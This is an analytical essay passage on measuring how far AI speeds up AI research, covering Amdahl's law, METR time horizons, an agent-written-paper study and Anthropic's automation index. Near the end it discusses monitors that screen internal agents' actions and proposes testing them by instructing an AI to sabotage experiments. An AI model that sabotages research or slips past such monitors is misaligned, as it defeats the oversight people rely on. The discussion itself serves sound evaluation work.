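An example illustrates the difference between the second and the third. Suppose that coding takes 30% of research time, and that choosing questions, designing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results take the other 70%. If AI made coding instantaneous, a project that took 100 days would take 70, so research would be 100/70, or about 1.43, times as fast. Even if AI wrote ten times as much code as people did, the project would still take 70 days.

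This is an example of Amdahl's law, which also lies behind Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If a task takes up a fraction *p* of the time and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* = 0.3, coding that is ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.37, so going from tenfold to infinitely fast coding adds hardly anything. Checking the code can also use up some of the gain. If staff have to spend 10 days on it, the project takes 80 days and the speed-up is only 1.25. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, whose AI system Claude reportedly writes over 80% of the code that the company adds to its products and tools. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint there, and the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

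The limit of 1.43 holds only if researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If writing code takes no time, they may choose projects that need more code and learn more from each one. The limit also rises as AI takes over other tasks, so it depends heavily on which ones people still have to do.

AI can also speed up research once without causing it to keep accelerating. Suppose a company needs 12 months to build each generation of AI, and then AI makes its research 1.43 times as fast. The next generation takes 8.4 months. If the new systems don't speed up research any further, and the work gets no harder, every later generation takes 8.4 months too. In a self-reinforcing speed-up, each new generation would shorten the wait again, perhaps to seven months and then to six, without extra staff or chips.

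Even careful measures cover only part of how AI improves AI. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a LessWrong post, proposes measuring how much faster a company's employees would have to work to be as useful as its AI. A fivefold acceleration of labour by this measure need not make research five times as fast, because research requires more than labour.

### What time horizons measure

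METR's time horizons measure capability. To find a system's 50% time horizon, METR gives it tasks that take skilled people different lengths of time, fits a curve to its success rate, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Those hours are the time a skilled person would need, although Anthropic describes them as how long the system could work. The AI might finish the same task much sooner.

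The longest estimates are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that are long enough. It described the Mythos result as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and in May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set. If a set contains only five tasks longer than 16 hours, completing three of them (60%) suggests a horizon above 16 hours and completing two (40%) suggests one below, so a single lucky result could move the estimate from one side to the other. If a system completes all five, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%, which could be at 30 hours or at 300.

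This makes it hard to use the trend to test for an explosion, because accelerating growth would show up in the newest and longest estimates, which are the least reliable. An apparent levelling-off could also just mean that METR had run out of hard tasks.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's figures, the most advanced model at the time had an 80% success rate only on tasks that take an expert about 70 minutes. A model that succeeds half the time is useful if people can quickly tell which attempts succeeded, but research results are often hard to check.

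Other tests of research ability have similar limits. In CORE-Bench, an AI gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. But Chan and colleagues point out that real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves coordinating several projects. They also note that the answers to public tests can leak into training data. Most of these tests cover software engineering, not the choice of what to study. Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

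### Agents on unpublished research questions

Most tests of AI research use tasks that a program can score. The main alternative has been to submit AI-written papers to conferences, but an acceptance is weak evidence if nobody knows how many papers the developer submitted. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Conference reviewing is also unpredictable. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

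In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and gave the central question of each to an AI agent, without the paper or its findings. One submission was about controlling the personas of language models. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model is meant to handle. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

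The agents did all of the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only for things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both authors said they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon, and settled for weaker projects. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a project after five. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

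Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own software. The model made many of the same mistakes, except that it spent almost all of its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

This is some of the best evidence we have about which parts of research AI can't yet do. If people still have to decide which results are worth pursuing, Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research, even if the engineering takes no time. But the study covered only two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The authors who graded the work knew that AI had written it and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent much longer on the question than the agents had. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

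The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. Before sharing any results, they asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The collaborators' median estimate of the agents' chance of earning at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections weren't a great surprise. But nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen.

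The study doesn't establish how much AI companies depend on this kind of research. Much of their progress may come from improving well-defined scores, which agents already do well. If so, AI could speed up development a great deal even while it writes poor conference papers.

It also doesn't show whether AI can judge research well enough to train better researchers. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors found, which is promising because developers could use a reliable reviewer to reward good work in training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewers a mix of the agents' papers and excellent papers by people would help show whether they can tell good research from bad.

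### Claude's 26%

The most prominent measure of how much research AI does is the prototype "R&D Automation Index" that Anthropic published in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as the level where AI "leads", it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved.

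In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. None of the work was at level 5. The share led by Claude had risen steeply, from below 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

It's less clear what the figure means. Anthropic based it on internal records, such as Slack messages, and says it used Claude to rate how much Claude had done. The ratings could still be right, but it would help if outsiders rated a sample of the same records.

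AI can also lead a larger share of the work without making research faster. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month without AI, then has AI lead 35 small extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, and the original 100 take as long as they used to. The index may not work like this in practice, but we can't rule that out from the percentage.

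The index could also make AI's effect look too small. If AI did nine-tenths of every task and a person had to do the rest, nothing would reach level 5, but research could be ten times as fast. So the absence of fully autonomous work doesn't show that AI has sped up research only a little. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the report's case about automated research missed the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

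In the same review, METR considered Anthropic's survey of staff about their use of the model and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It saw problems with the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it was hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Someone who watches an AI write a program in a minute may well feel much faster, even if they then spend hours debugging it.

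### Metrics that would tell us more

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. They don't think that any one of them is enough. These six are the most relevant to an intelligence explosion:

| Metric | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Results of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI on the same research tasks | Whether people still add anything | The answer depends on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
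| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks still need people | More time spent on checking could mean worse AI or more careful staff |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing them | A growing company may hire more people even as AI does more |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether more of it goes to AI that works inside the company | Using more computing power doesn't mean getting more research done |
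| Spending on computing as a share of research spending | A shift from people to machines | The price of chips could rise |
| Computing power needed to reach a given level of performance | How fast AI methods are improving | The cause could be more staff or more experiments |

The comparison between people and AI comes closest to the kind of experiment Dietterich wanted. Researchers could randomly assign projects to teams with and without AI and measure how long each project took. This would give an estimate of the speed-up, at least for the projects in the experiment. However, recruiting skilled researchers is expensive.

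None of the fourteen metrics directly measures whether the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Measuring that would require tracking the last metric in the table for several years, along with growth in staff and computing power, and estimating how much of the improvement those two don't explain. Economists have to do something similar to estimate the returns to research.

Chen and colleagues give another reason for caution about the fourth quantity. Nearly all the papers they survey are about what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves by a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. Very few are about systems that also improve the way they make improvements. The survey also mentions a problem called "scientific amnesia", in which AI research systems get better results from one round of work to the next but learn nothing general about how to do research. Such a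 system can produce a long series of improvements without becoming the better designer that Good's loop requires.

It also helps to decide in advance what measurement would change our minds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says nobody knows what values of metrics like those Chan and colleagues propose would indicate too much risk. We also don't know what values would be evidence for an explosion. If Claude's share reaches 60% next year, someone who expects an explosion will probably call it confirmation, and a sceptic will point out that people still do 40%. They could disagree more usefully if each said now how much they expect research to speed up by then.

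### When people can still see the loop

Some of the metrics Chan and colleagues propose concern oversight, which they define as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. This matters to Chalmers's argument because one of his possible defeaters is a decision to stop, and people are less likely to make that decision in time if they don't know what their systems are doing.

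Anthropic has also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second monitor checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week, about 50 of which reach a person.

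We can't tell from these numbers whether oversight is working, because a low rate of blocked actions could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. To tell these apart, Chan and colleagues suggest instructing an AI to sabotage experiments in a safe copy of the company's systems and counting how often the monitors catch it. The low rate would be more reassuring if the monitors caught 95% of the attempts, although an AI that sabotages experiments on instruction may behave differently from one that does so for its own reasons.

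### Figures that come from the companies

The regular figures on how much AI research is automated come from the companies doing the automating. They choose what to measure and when to publish, and they have an interest in looking both advanced and careful. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says that public information depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It also warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

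Outsiders can measure some things without the companies' help. Kirgis and colleagues needed only a few thousand dollars per run and two groups of willing authors, and other teams could repeat their test with more papers and newer models. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups could also use public sources to estimate how many researchers each company has and how it uses its computing power. But nobody outside a company can see how long its research would have taken without AI, or test its most capable unreleased systems.

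Anthropic says it will let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could check the company's ratings against the original records. With enough computing power, they could also run the test of two designers and their successors, and publish the result even if it made the company's systems look less impressive than they do in its announcements.
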